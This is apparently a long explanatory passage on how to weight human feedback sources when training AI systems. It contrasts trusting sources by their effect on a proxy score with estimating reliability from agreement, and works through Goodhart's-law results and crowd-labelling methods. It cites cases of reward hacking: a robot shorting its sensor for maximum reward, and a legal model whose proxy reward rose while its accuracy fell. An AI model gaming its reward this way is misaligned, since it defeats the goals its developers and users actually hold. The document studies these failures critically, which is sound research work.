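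When each source's weight equals its effect on the score, the gain in value is the gain in score multiplied by a slope, which is the average change in value per extra point of score across the sources. The slope is 1 in case A and −1 in case B. The gain in score is the variance of the score effects divided by their mean. It is positive whenever the sources differ in their effects and the average effect is above zero, so score-based trust will seem to work in either case. The engineer would need to know the slope to tell the two cases apart, and it cannot be worked out from the score record.

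Even when the slope is positive, weighting by score can also give less value than it should. Suppose the effects on value are 4, 3, 1 and 4, so that the score matches value for everyone except Dan. Weighting by score raises average value from 3 to 3.25 but gives Dan no weight. Weighting by value would raise the average to 3.5.

The calculation assumes that effects are additive, meaning that the effect of following several sources is the weighted average of their separate effects. That assumption fails if the clerk's advice to "open the letter tonight" helps only when the reply also includes the court's phone number, which the debt adviser supplied. The example also treats what people want as a single number, although different users may want different things, and it assumes that the sources keep giving the same advice after their weights change.

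Frank's full equation relaxes the last assumption by adding a second term, the average of each source's weight times the change in its value, with weights scaled to have a mean of 1. Suppose that in case A, Ana learns what earns weight and starts writing to earn it, so her effect on value drops from 4 to 3. Her scaled weight is 2, so the extra term is (2 × −1) / 4, or −0.5, and average value ends at 2.75 instead of 3.25. The change lowers average value twice as much as it would have with equal weights, because the rule had already given her twice the average weight.

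### Where the premises fail

The argument doesn't apply when developers want advice only to speed up learning. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues didn't ask for feedback on whether the robot should grasp the cup, so a source whose comments lead it away from the cup has given bad advice.

Developers often want both kinds of help from the same person. The clerk may know which phrases confuse people and also think that the charity should care less about the button. If nine of her suggestions each raise the score by 1 point and her objection to soothing lowers it by 5, her average effect is still a gain of 0.4 points. A method that gives her a single weight would still count her feedback, though she would gain weight by dropping the objection. A method that sets trust separately for each action would discard the objection and keep the rest.

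The claim that corrective advice lowers the score also has exceptions. If two replies win equally many presses but only one states the deadline correctly, following the clerk's advice doesn't lower the score. Some faults in a score don't affect behaviour at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to the true reward of every output. Someone who complains that all the scores are too high is right, but correcting them wouldn't change any choices.

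Corrective advice is most likely to lower the score when the things people value compete for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that ranks online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

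If none of the quantities can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. Maximising the proxy instead raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. Suppose someone advises raising well-being from 0 to 1. This would lower revenue and engagement by about 0.07 combined but raise the true total by about 0.93. The advice is good, but because it lowers the proxy score, the person who gave it would be trusted less under a score-based system.

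Earlier in training, the same advice would not have lowered the score, because the system still had attention to spare and could improve all four quantities together. The premise therefore becomes more accurate as training goes on. Once a system has the highest score it can reach, any change in its behaviour will lower the score or leave it unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually push true value below any given level if two conditions hold. The omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough, and its loss must be too great for any achievable amount of the other quantities to make up. In their simulation of the content example, true value rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two of the four quantities the proxy included.

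### How a partly valid score can help and then harm

Few scores are as bad as the one in case B. To study scores that are roughly right, researchers model a score as the true goal plus an error, and examine what happens to the goal as selection by score becomes stricter.

Whether choosing high scorers keeps helping depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, first assume that the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve. A very high score then usually reflects some real quality as well as some luck, so choosing high scorers continues to help. They then keep the goal within fixed limits and let the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The top scores now come mostly from huge errors. As selection gets stricter,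 the average value of the goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

For such errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call excellent, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 it is safe to select down to the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires 0.99995. If the charity had 100 annotators and its errors were of this kind, it should hesitate to keep only the ten with the best record on the button. If the errors followed a bell curve, it could be much more selective.

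They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how far past content would shape a user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one that did best on the designers' measure scored only 986. They don't offer this as evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that choosing the top scorer on a measure can give a terrible result even when the measure correlates well with the true goal overall.

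Errors in a score often depend on the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that they don't. They distinguish four outcomes of pushing a score ever higher:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the score becomes less and less informative among top candidates, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
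- **Weak:** the goal stalls below its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

With bell curves, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is then roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

The fraction is the slope of the goal on the score, which also separated case A from case B. In case B, the variance of the goal is 2.5, the variance of the error is 10 and their covariance is −5, so the fraction is −1. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive and the outcome is benign. A score can be quite inaccurate and still useful, as long as its errors aren't strongly negatively correlated with the goal. In another example, Majka and El-Mhamdi let huge errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and strict selection then drives the goal towards its minimum.

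*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the usual penalty for moving a language model far from its starting model isn't always enough to limit the damage. If large errors in the proxy reward are common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. Optimising under the penalty does make the model more useful when large errors are rare and independent of usefulness.

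Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always end in a lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score* summarises an analysis of methods that apply a proxy while a finished model is answering. Depending on the conditions, the true reward may improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline at once, or decline and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a decline during training, in a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On 320 examples compared before and after training, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal phrasing. If that reward had determined whose feedback to trust, a lawyer who preferred short, correct answers would probably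 have been trusted less.

Something similar has happened with written rules. *Optimizing the Score* describes an automatic process for improving prompts that removed correct compliance rules because the labels it used as its standard were corrupted.

Wang and colleagues report that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before. Score-based trust would probably make this retraining less effective, because the new feedback would count mainly when it came from people who already agreed with the score.

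Another remedy is to stop optimising before it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) develops a stopping rule that provably does this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point where harm begins in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the developer's intention. These positions are compatible, since a stopping rule has to assume something about the size of the gap. Nobody has a reliable figure for that size in the case of a chat assistant.

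The danger of a faulty objective also grows with the system's capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of systems exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability to the right degree makes the objective useful. Without such a limit, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want to make the objective safe. A rule that discards feedback because it conflicts with the current objective removes some of this information.

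### Why a learner can't discover the fault from its reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that even a clever system can't work out from experience that its reward is wrong without further assumptions or other data. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might consider baking cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be the faulty one and the reward for showering could be correct.

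In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards would. Their theorem is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

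The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward in every situation is 1 minus the original, and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed reward stays the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects 80 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other. The two totals always add up to 100, so no behaviour can do well in both.

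Cases A and B are a small example of this. Each effect on value in case B is 4 minus the corresponding effect in case A, while the effects on the score are the same in both cases.

The theorem is a worst-case result that assumes almost total ignorance of how rewards are corrupted, but designers usually know something about how their sensors fail. Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem gives no reason to think that a particular score is wrong.

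But a second result shows that a little knowledge may not be enough. The agent knows that at most a few situations have corrupt rewards, that most situations offer a reasonable true reward, and that it can move freely between them. Even if it tries to allow for corruption, it can do almost as badly as possible, because it settles on whichever situation looks best, and that one may be corrupt. With ten situations at risk of corruption, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step.

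### What information would help

Everitt and colleagues identify two kinds of information that let an agent learn the true reward. There may be safe situations where its designers have made sure that what it learns about rewards is correct, such as the laboratory where they built it. Or the agent may learn about a situation from outside it. In the shower, the robot has only its broken sensor, but in the kitchen it could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. It could also learn from stories or from watching people.

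The clerk gives the charity this second kind of information. She can judge a soothing reply without being the frightened person who receives it, so her judgment doesn't depend on whatever makes such people press the button. If the charity then weights her judgment by button presses, it loses the independent evidence that could have exposed the fault.

Outside observers are enough only if the number of corrupt observations is limited. If at most q of the observation points are corrupt, the agent needs more than 2q views of the same situation to guarantee that a majority are right, so five views can cope with two corrupt ones. Without such a limit, cross-checking also fails, because the agent can't distinguish a world where every observation is correct from one where all of them are wrong in a consistent way. Annotators who share a taste for confident prose come close to the second case. Everitt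 and colleagues designed this limit for faulty sensors, and say that human misjudgment probably needs different assumptions.

The charity needs an *independent check*, a way to tell whether a source is right without relying on the source or on the standard in dispute. It could phone a sample of users three months later and ask whether they met the court's deadline. It could also use questions with known answers, provided that nobody wrote the answers with the button in mind. If cases A and B were the only possibilities, the engineer could tell them apart by checking only Ana, whose advice would have a true effect of 4 in one case and 0 in the other.

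A check of this kind can be wrong too. For example, someone may have met the deadline by taking out a ruinous loan. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that replacing a flawed objective with a method for learning what people value can move the problem up a level, since nobody can specify a perfect objective for that method either. It concludes that a system should treat all feedback as open to question and be able to revise its standard at every level. An imperfect telephone survey can still be useful to the charity, as long as its errors have different causes from the button's.

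Without such a check, the system can rely less on the score. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among situations with a high observed reward, instead of going to the one with the highest. This works if good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones. When at most 0.1 per cent are corrupt, and the agent can stay wherever it chooses, it loses no more than about 0.06 per step.

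The engineer with four sources could do something similar by adding 2 to every weight, making them 6, 5, 3 and 2. The covariance stays the same and the mean weight doubles, so every change in the averages is half as large. Average value rises to 2.625 instead of 3.25 in case A, and falls to 1.375 instead of 0.75 in case B. Dan also has an eighth of the total weight, so his advice can still affect what the system does.

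## Estimating reliability from agreement among sources

We can estimate how reliable each person is by comparing their answers with everyone else's. On factual questions, someone who keeps disagreeing with the others is probably wrong more often than the others are. This method needs no reward or answer key, so the debt charity could use it to weight its five sources without counting button presses.

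### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method was developed for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody may know who was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway.

Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability that she reports each label when the true label is yes and when it is no. One annotator might recognise 95 per cent of the true yeses but also say yes to 30 per cent of the noes, and the table distinguishes her from someone who errs equally often on both. The model also assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

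If the engineer knew the error tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. If she knew the true labels, she could fill in the tables by counting. She knows neither, so the method guesses one, calculates the other, and goes back and forth until the numbers settle. In the version that Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) give in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, the two updates are

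qᵢ(k) = d(k) × A₁(yᵢ₁, k) × A₂(yᵢ₂, k) × … / (the same product, summed over every possible label)

Aₘ(j, k) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that m labelled j) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that m labelled)

Here qᵢ(k) is the current probability that item i has true label k, yᵢₘ is the label annotator m gave it, and Aₘ(j, k) is the probability that m reports j when the true label is k. The share d(k) of items with true label k is the average of qᵢ(k) over all items.

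In a small example, Eve, Finn and Gita mark whether four replies state a court deadline correctly. The method starts from the share of yes votes.

| Reply | Eve | Finn | Gita | Starting probability of yes | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so d(yes) is 0.5. Eve said yes to replies 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of that 2, so her estimated chance of saying yes to a correct reply is 0.83. By the same calculation, her estimated chance of saying yes to an incorrect reply is 0.17. Finn's figures are the same because Finn gave the same labels. Gita's are 0.67 and 0.33.

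For reply 2, the product for yes is now 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, and the product for no is 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67. The first is 12.5 times the second, so the probability of yes rises from 0.67 to 0.93. A second pass estimates Eve's and Finn's accuracy at 95 per cent and Gita's at 53. With more passes, the estimates converge to 100 per cent for Eve and Finn and 50 for Gita, which is chance. Four replies are far too few to support such conclusions about anyone, but the method works the same way with thousands.

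Estimating reliability from agreement often works. Ibrahim and colleagues report results for three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Compared with majority voting, Dawid–Skene cut the share of wrong labels from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent on a document-search task, from 21.3 to 12.0 on identifying birds, and from 10.3 to 7.3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But another method of estimating reliability, which gives each annotator a single accuracy and assumes everyone labels every item, did worse than majority voting on all three tasks and got 49 per cent of the sentence pairs wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid–Skene estimates are sensitive to errors in the model's assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them.

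### Truth discovery in databases and websites

Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases and websites use the same idea under the name *truth discovery*. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe dozens of versions. One of them, from Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, handles categories and measurements together:

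1. Start with a guess at the truth for every entry, such as the most common city and the average height.
2. For each source k, add up the distances between its entries and the current guesses, and call the total Dₖ. A city is either right or wrong, while for a height the distance depends on the size of the gap.
3. Give source k the weight wₖ = −log(Dₖ / (D₁ + D₂ + … )).
4. Replace each guess with the answer closest to the sources' entries, counting each source by its weight.
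5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop changing.

If three sources account for 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the total distance, their weights are about 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5, so the first outweighs the other two combined. In one example, two databases list Joe's city as New York and a third lists it as Washington. Majority voting picks New York, but the algorithm correctly picks Washington because the third database has been more accurate on other entries.

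Much of that evidence came from people's heights, since the cities alone didn't clearly separate the best database from the worst. The algorithm therefore assumes that a source that is good on heights is also good on cities. This could help a dissenter like the court clerk, who would earn weight by agreeing with everyone about deadlines and keep that weight when she objected to soothing. It could also help someone with accurate facts and a bad goal, such as a lender's well-informed employee.

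Li, Li and colleagues prefer a variant that divides by the largest Dₖ instead of the sum, to separate the sources more sharply. The source furthest from the current guesses then gets a weight of −log(1), which is zero, even if it is only slightly worse than the next one.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested methods of this kind on data they had expected to be clean, from 55 stock-price websites and 38 flight-information websites. The sites disagreed on 70 per cent of the items, and only 70 per cent of the correct values appeared on a majority of the sites. The methods found the correct value for 96 per cent of items on average. No method was consistently best, and poor estimates of how trustworthy the sites were could make results worse.

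For flights, the researchers checked the results against the airlines' own websites. For stocks, they had no such authority, so they took a vote among five popular financial sites. The stock results therefore partly measure how well a vote among many sites matches a vote among five of them.

### Why the circle need not be vicious

According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, all these methods rate sources as reliable if they often provide true information, and count information as true if reliable sources support it. Each judgment depends on the other, which looks like the circularity that made button presses useless for judging the clerk's complaint about them.

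The difference is that many separate agreements have to fit together, as in a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right with a fixed probability p, whatever the true answer is. Define an annotator's skill as s = 2p − 1, so that a coin has skill 0 and a perfect annotator has skill 1. Let c₁₂ be the share of items on which the first two agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, c₁₂ = s₁ × s₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. It follows that

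s₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the engineer has no true answers, but knows that the first and second annotators agree on 74 per cent of items, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Then c₁₂ is 0.48, c₁₃ is 0.32 and c₂₃ is 0.24, so s₁² is 0.64. If we take the positive root, s₁ is 0.8, which means the first annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, the second 80 per cent and the third 70 per cent.

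Ibrahim and colleagues give the conditions for estimating full error tables this way. At least three annotators must label enough of the same items, and their answers must depend on the truth, since agreement with someone who answers at random contains no information. The annotators' errors must be independent given the truth, and their error rates must not change from item to item. Under these conditions, adding annotators helps a great deal. Five independent annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time. However, the alternating method can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess.

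Even then, the data don't determine the sign of s₁. The equation gives s₁², so s₁ could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. In that case the three annotators are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and every true label is the opposite of what the engineer thought. The three pairs of annotators would still agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of items. This mirror solution fits any amount of data exactly as well as the original, like the mirror world in the proof by Everitt and colleagues.

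To rule it out, the engineer needs information from outside the annotators' labels. A few trusted labels are enough, as is knowing that one particular annotator is right more than half the time. Usually, she assumes that most annotators are better than chance, which is very reasonable for court deadlines but less obviously so for a question on which a popular belief is false.

Most truth-discovery methods make this assumption implicitly by giving all sources equal weight at the start. The survey warns that the result then relies on the majority, and that the way a program breaks ties can change the final weights considerably. In its example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians, and all three disagree about Gandhi. The second and third sources each match the majority on four of the other five. They differ on George Washington, where the second is right, and on Barack Obama,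 where the first and third both give the false answer Kenya.

In the published solution, the program breaks the tie on Gandhi in favor of the second source. That source is then rated the most reliable and outvotes the other two on Obama, so the method correctly selects Hawaii. But the second and third sources start in exactly symmetrical positions. If the program had broken the tie in favor of the third source, the same rule would have rated that source the most reliable, kept Kenya as Obama's birthplace and changed Washington's to Maryland.

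### Copying and shared bias

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose three annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time, but the second copies the first. Those two always agree, so c₁₂ is 1, and each agrees with the third on 58 per cent of items, so c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.16. The formula gives s₁² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100 per cent for the first two annotators and 58 per cent for the third, who is just as accurate as they are. The estimate for the first two would still be 100 per cent if they were right only 60 per cent of the time. In the hand-worked example, Finn may have been copying Eve, and the method could not have detected it.

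Copying is common among websites, and Li, Dong and colleagues found that sites often shared low-quality data. Some methods detect copying by looking for sources that share many mistakes, since independent sources seldom make the same one. These methods need an estimate of the truth to recognise a mistake, so they estimate copying and truth together. If a copied error has already received the most votes, they won't recognise it as an error.

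People can also make the same mistakes without copying, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention annotators with similar training as an example. One remedy they describe sorts annotators into groups whose answers are correlated, estimates a single verdict for each group, and then combines the verdicts. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this improved both majority voting and Dawid–Skene. It prevents a large group with a shared bias from counting as dozens of independent annotators, but it can't help if every group has that bias.

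When all the annotators share a bias, the hidden "true label" can end up representing something other than the truth, because the method finds whatever best explains their agreement. If they all mark confident replies as accurate, the label may represent confidence instead of accuracy, and the annotator who responds most consistently to a confident tone will then get the highest accuracy score.

### Two factions of honest annotators

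Estimating reliability from agreement has a different problem when people disagree about values. Suppose five sincere, careful annotators label 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They all agree on 80. On the other 20, where a reply can be comforting or useful but not both, three annotators take one side and two the other.

If the method takes the majority's labels as true, the three have made no mistakes and the two are right 80 per cent of the time. An engineer might put the three at 99 per cent, to allow for the odd slip. When the annotators next split 3–2 along the same lines, and both labels are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority are

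(0.99 / 0.01)³ × (0.20 / 0.80)² = 970,299 / 16

or about 60,000 to 1. If all five had an accuracy of 80 per cent, the same split would give odds of only 4 to 1.

The method reaches this kind of confidence without any new labels. Starting from the shares of votes, it estimates that the three in the majority are 92 per cent accurate and the two in the minority 88 per cent, which makes the odds 28 to 1 that the majority is right about a disputed reply. The next pass raises those odds above 170,000 to 1. This happens because the first pass lowers the minority's estimated accuracy, which makes the majority's labels look more certain, and that lowers the minority's estimated accuracy again.

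An engineer who started by trusting the two in the minority would find support for them in the same data. If the two are assumed to be 99 per cent accurate and the three 80 per cent accurate, the odds on a disputed reply are about 153 to 1 in favour of the minority, and further passes raise them. The majority's version still fits the model better overall, because it explains the labels with 40 individual mistakes instead of 60. That would be a good reason to favour it if the labels were independent attempts to report a fact.

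If two annotators disagree with the rest on the same 20 of 100 replies, that is strong evidence that their mistakes aren't independent. Two annotators who each made 20 independent mistakes would be expected to share about four, and the chance of their sharing all 20 is less than 1 in 10²⁰. An engineer who looked only at the reliability scores would see two mediocre annotators. If she also checked where they disagreed with the rest, she would see that they did so on the same replies, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions in the same way or had a different view of what makes a reply acceptable. She would have to ask them which it was, or use a model that allows subgroups to have different answers.

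### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method for training language models that bases its estimates of annotators' reliability on the Dawid–Skene model. RGPO assumes that each pair of replies has a hidden true preference: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then alternates between estimating these preferences and estimating a three-by-three error table for each annotator.

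An annotator's reliability score is her average chance of reporting the true preference correctly, taken over the three possibilities. For every pair that it doesn't discard as a tie, RGPO trains the model towards the more probable preference and sets the strength of training by how far the annotators who took a side agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one of the replies, the strength is

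½ × [tanh(1 − H) + 1], where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

H is the entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The tanh function keeps the strength within a narrow range. A unanimous pair gets about 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators gets about 0.51.

This softens the result of the faction example. With reliability scores of 0.99 for the three annotators in the majority and 0.80 for the other two, a disputed reply would get a strength of about 0.53, whereas odds of 60,000 to 1 imply near-certainty. The majority still decides the direction of training every time, and the other two can only make the model learn the majority's preference a little less strongly.

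Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two small open models, with three ways of training directly on preferred and rejected replies, two sets of human comparisons, and three measures of success. RGPO scored higher than training on a plain combination of the votes in 32 of the 36 results, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. In the best case, a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 69.1 to 85.4 per cent. Some gains recovered losses that training had caused. On the harder set of comparisons, one training method had cut a model's win rate on difficult requests from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1 per cent.

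Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that most of the benefit comes from re-estimating the preferences. In the test where the full method raised the win rate from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, the win rate was 42.5 per cent without the reliability estimates and 45.4 per cent without the adjustable training strength. Simply dropping the judgments that annotators had marked as unsure gave 45.2 per cent, about half of the full gain.

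RGPO also classifies many more pairs as ties, raising their share from 12 to 29 per cent on one dataset and from 12 to 32 per cent on the other. One effect is that the model learns nothing from contested pairs. This is a cautious response to disagreement, but it also leaves out whatever the annotators disagreed about.

The second dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, treating all the first-listed ratings as one person's, all the second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. RGPO gave the six positions reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, and training usually improved. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions differ in systematic ways. That may be true, but the improvement can't be evidence that RGPO found the more reliable people.

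The RGPO paper describes the hidden preference as a statistical way to combine conflicting judgments and says that it "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". This is a fair account of the aim, but the calculation still treats departures from the hidden preference as errors and lowers the estimated reliability of whoever makes them. In one of the paper's examples, four annotators split 2–2 over which of two lists of tips for keeping food warm is better. RGPO chose a winner and slightly lowered the estimated reliability of the two annotators who preferred the other list, though nothing suggests that they had made a mistake.

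### Consensus compared with the task score

Agreement-based trust avoids one fault of score-based trust. If most of the charity's annotators think that soothing replies do harm, they will agree with each other, and their weights will stay high even if few people press the button. Weighting by presses would discount all of them. Guo and colleagues mention a more practical advantage for their multi-trainer system, MTIRL: agreement is available from the start, while filtering advice by reward works poorly when rewards are rare.

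Guo and colleagues' system raises or lowers its trust in a trainer according to the margin of the group's verdict. A new trainer starts at 0.5. If she disagrees with a verdict that the system considers 80 per cent likely to be right, the margin is 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), and its trust in her falls to 1 / 2.6, or about 0.38. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half the trainers are better than a baseline and that there is a correct reward to find. They say this differs from combining people's preferences, where a consensus is neither correct nor wrong. Most feedback on a chat assistant combines judgements that can be correct or wrong with personal preferences.

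Task scores are a better guide to reliability than agreement when most annotators share a factual mistake. If four of five annotators had the court's deadline wrong, weighting them by agreement would give less weight to the one who had it right, whereas counting the users who met the deadline could show that her advice worked.

When reliability is estimated from agreement, the majority's view can replace what a minority values, just as the score can when trust is based on scores. The clerk could be marked down under either method. The two clickers answer at random, so the estimated truth depends mostly on the clerk, the lender's employee and the debt adviser. On accurate replies, the adviser slightly prefers the better-written soothing version, and the employee always prefers it. If many comparisons were like that, the adviser and the employee would often agree, and the method would rate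 the employee as reliable and the clerk as less reliable.

The charity could discount a source only if she does badly on both measures. This would protect people whom only one measure misjudges, provided the measures go wrong for different reasons. If annotators like a reassuring tone as much as frightened users do, both measures would have the same error.

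## Genuine disagreement counted as poor quality

Developers who buy labels from crowdworkers usually discard some workers' labels before training a model, in effect giving those workers a reliability weight of zero. They do this to exclude people who didn't do the work. But if they identify those people by their unusual answers, they can also exclude people who worked carefully and disagreed.

### Spam, error and sincere disagreement

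*Spam* means answers from someone who isn't trying to do the task, such as a worker who clicks through it for the money. An *error* is a wrong answer from someone who is trying, and who would usually take it back if somebody pointed it out. A *sincere disagreement* is an answer that someone would stand by after rereading the question and hearing why others answered differently, though it may still be wrong.

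Suppose the debt charity hires a large panel to mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and the majority accepts 80 of them. Four of the annotators behave like this:

| Annotator | Replies on which she matches the majority |
|---|---|
| Clicks "acceptable" every time | 80 |
| Agrees with the majority on the 60 replies she reads, and guesses on the other 40 | about 80 |
| Misreads the instructions and rejects 20 acceptable replies that mention court fees | 80 |
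| The court clerk, who rejects 20 soothing replies that the majority accepts | 80 |

The first two are spamming for some or all of the task, the third made a mistake, and the clerk sincerely disagrees. A filter that measures distance from the consensus gives all four the same score.

The most direct way to tell errors from disagreements is to ask the annotators. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, the annotators reviewed the cases where their labels differed. In many cases they decided that both labels were correct. Most of the remaining differences came from reading a comment in different ways, and the annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

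Missing answers can look like disagreement too. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of their apparent disagreement with the others came from the items they left blank.

### How MACE and CrowdTruth score annotators

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes an obvious flaw in filtering annotators by simple agreement. Removing whoever agrees least with the others always raises agreement among those who remain, however good that person's work was. A developer could keep raising agreement this way until only one annotator was left.

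Their alternative, MACE, estimates the true labels and the annotators' competence together, as Dawid–Skene does, but with a simpler account of how people answer. With probability θ, which is her competence, an annotator gives the true label. Otherwise she is spamming, and picks a label out of a habit that has nothing to do with the item, such as always choosing the first option. Her chance of giving the true label is therefore

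θ + (1 − θ) × h

where h is the chance that her habit produces that label anyway.

MACE can distinguish some of the four annotators. If we treat the majority's verdicts as the truth, the best fit for the constant clicker is θ = 0, because her answers never depend on the reply. The annotator who guesses on 40 replies gets 0.6. The clerk gets 0.75, because she accepts 60 of the 80 replies that the majority accepts and rejects all 20 that it rejects. Someone who paid attention three-quarters of the time and otherwise clicked "unacceptable" would, on average, produce the same pattern. The annotator who misread the instructions also gets 0.75. In this model an honest attempt always produces the true label, so MACE has to count any other label as spam. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

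MACE works well where there are right answers. On three language tasks with expert answers, such as deciding which of two events came first, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator got right. The correlation for raw agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81.

CrowdTruth assumes that disagreement often reveals an ambiguous item rather than poor work. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) calculates a worker's quality by multiplying her average agreement with each other worker by her agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Both numbers are between 0 and 1, and both give less weight to items that workers disagree about. The method recalculates all the scores until they settle.

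This protects people on evenly divided questions more than it protects a lone dissenter. If ten equally weighted workers split 5–5 on a yes-or-no item, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, and the item gets a weight of 0.44. If they split 9–1, 36 pairs agree and the weight is 0.8. An item on which the clerk disagrees with the other nine therefore counts almost twice as much towards her score as one that splits the panel evenly.

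### Filters tested on real spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested four ways to filter annotators on questions where people can reasonably differ: MACE, CrowdTruth, Cohen's kappa and random removal. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, and the researchers averaged it over each annotator's pairings with the others. Each method ranked the annotators, and the researchers removed progressively more of them from the bottom.

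They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers and kept their answers:

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations | Answer 16 opinion questions about crowdwork |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| People | 123 | 207 |
| Spammers | 19 | 40 |
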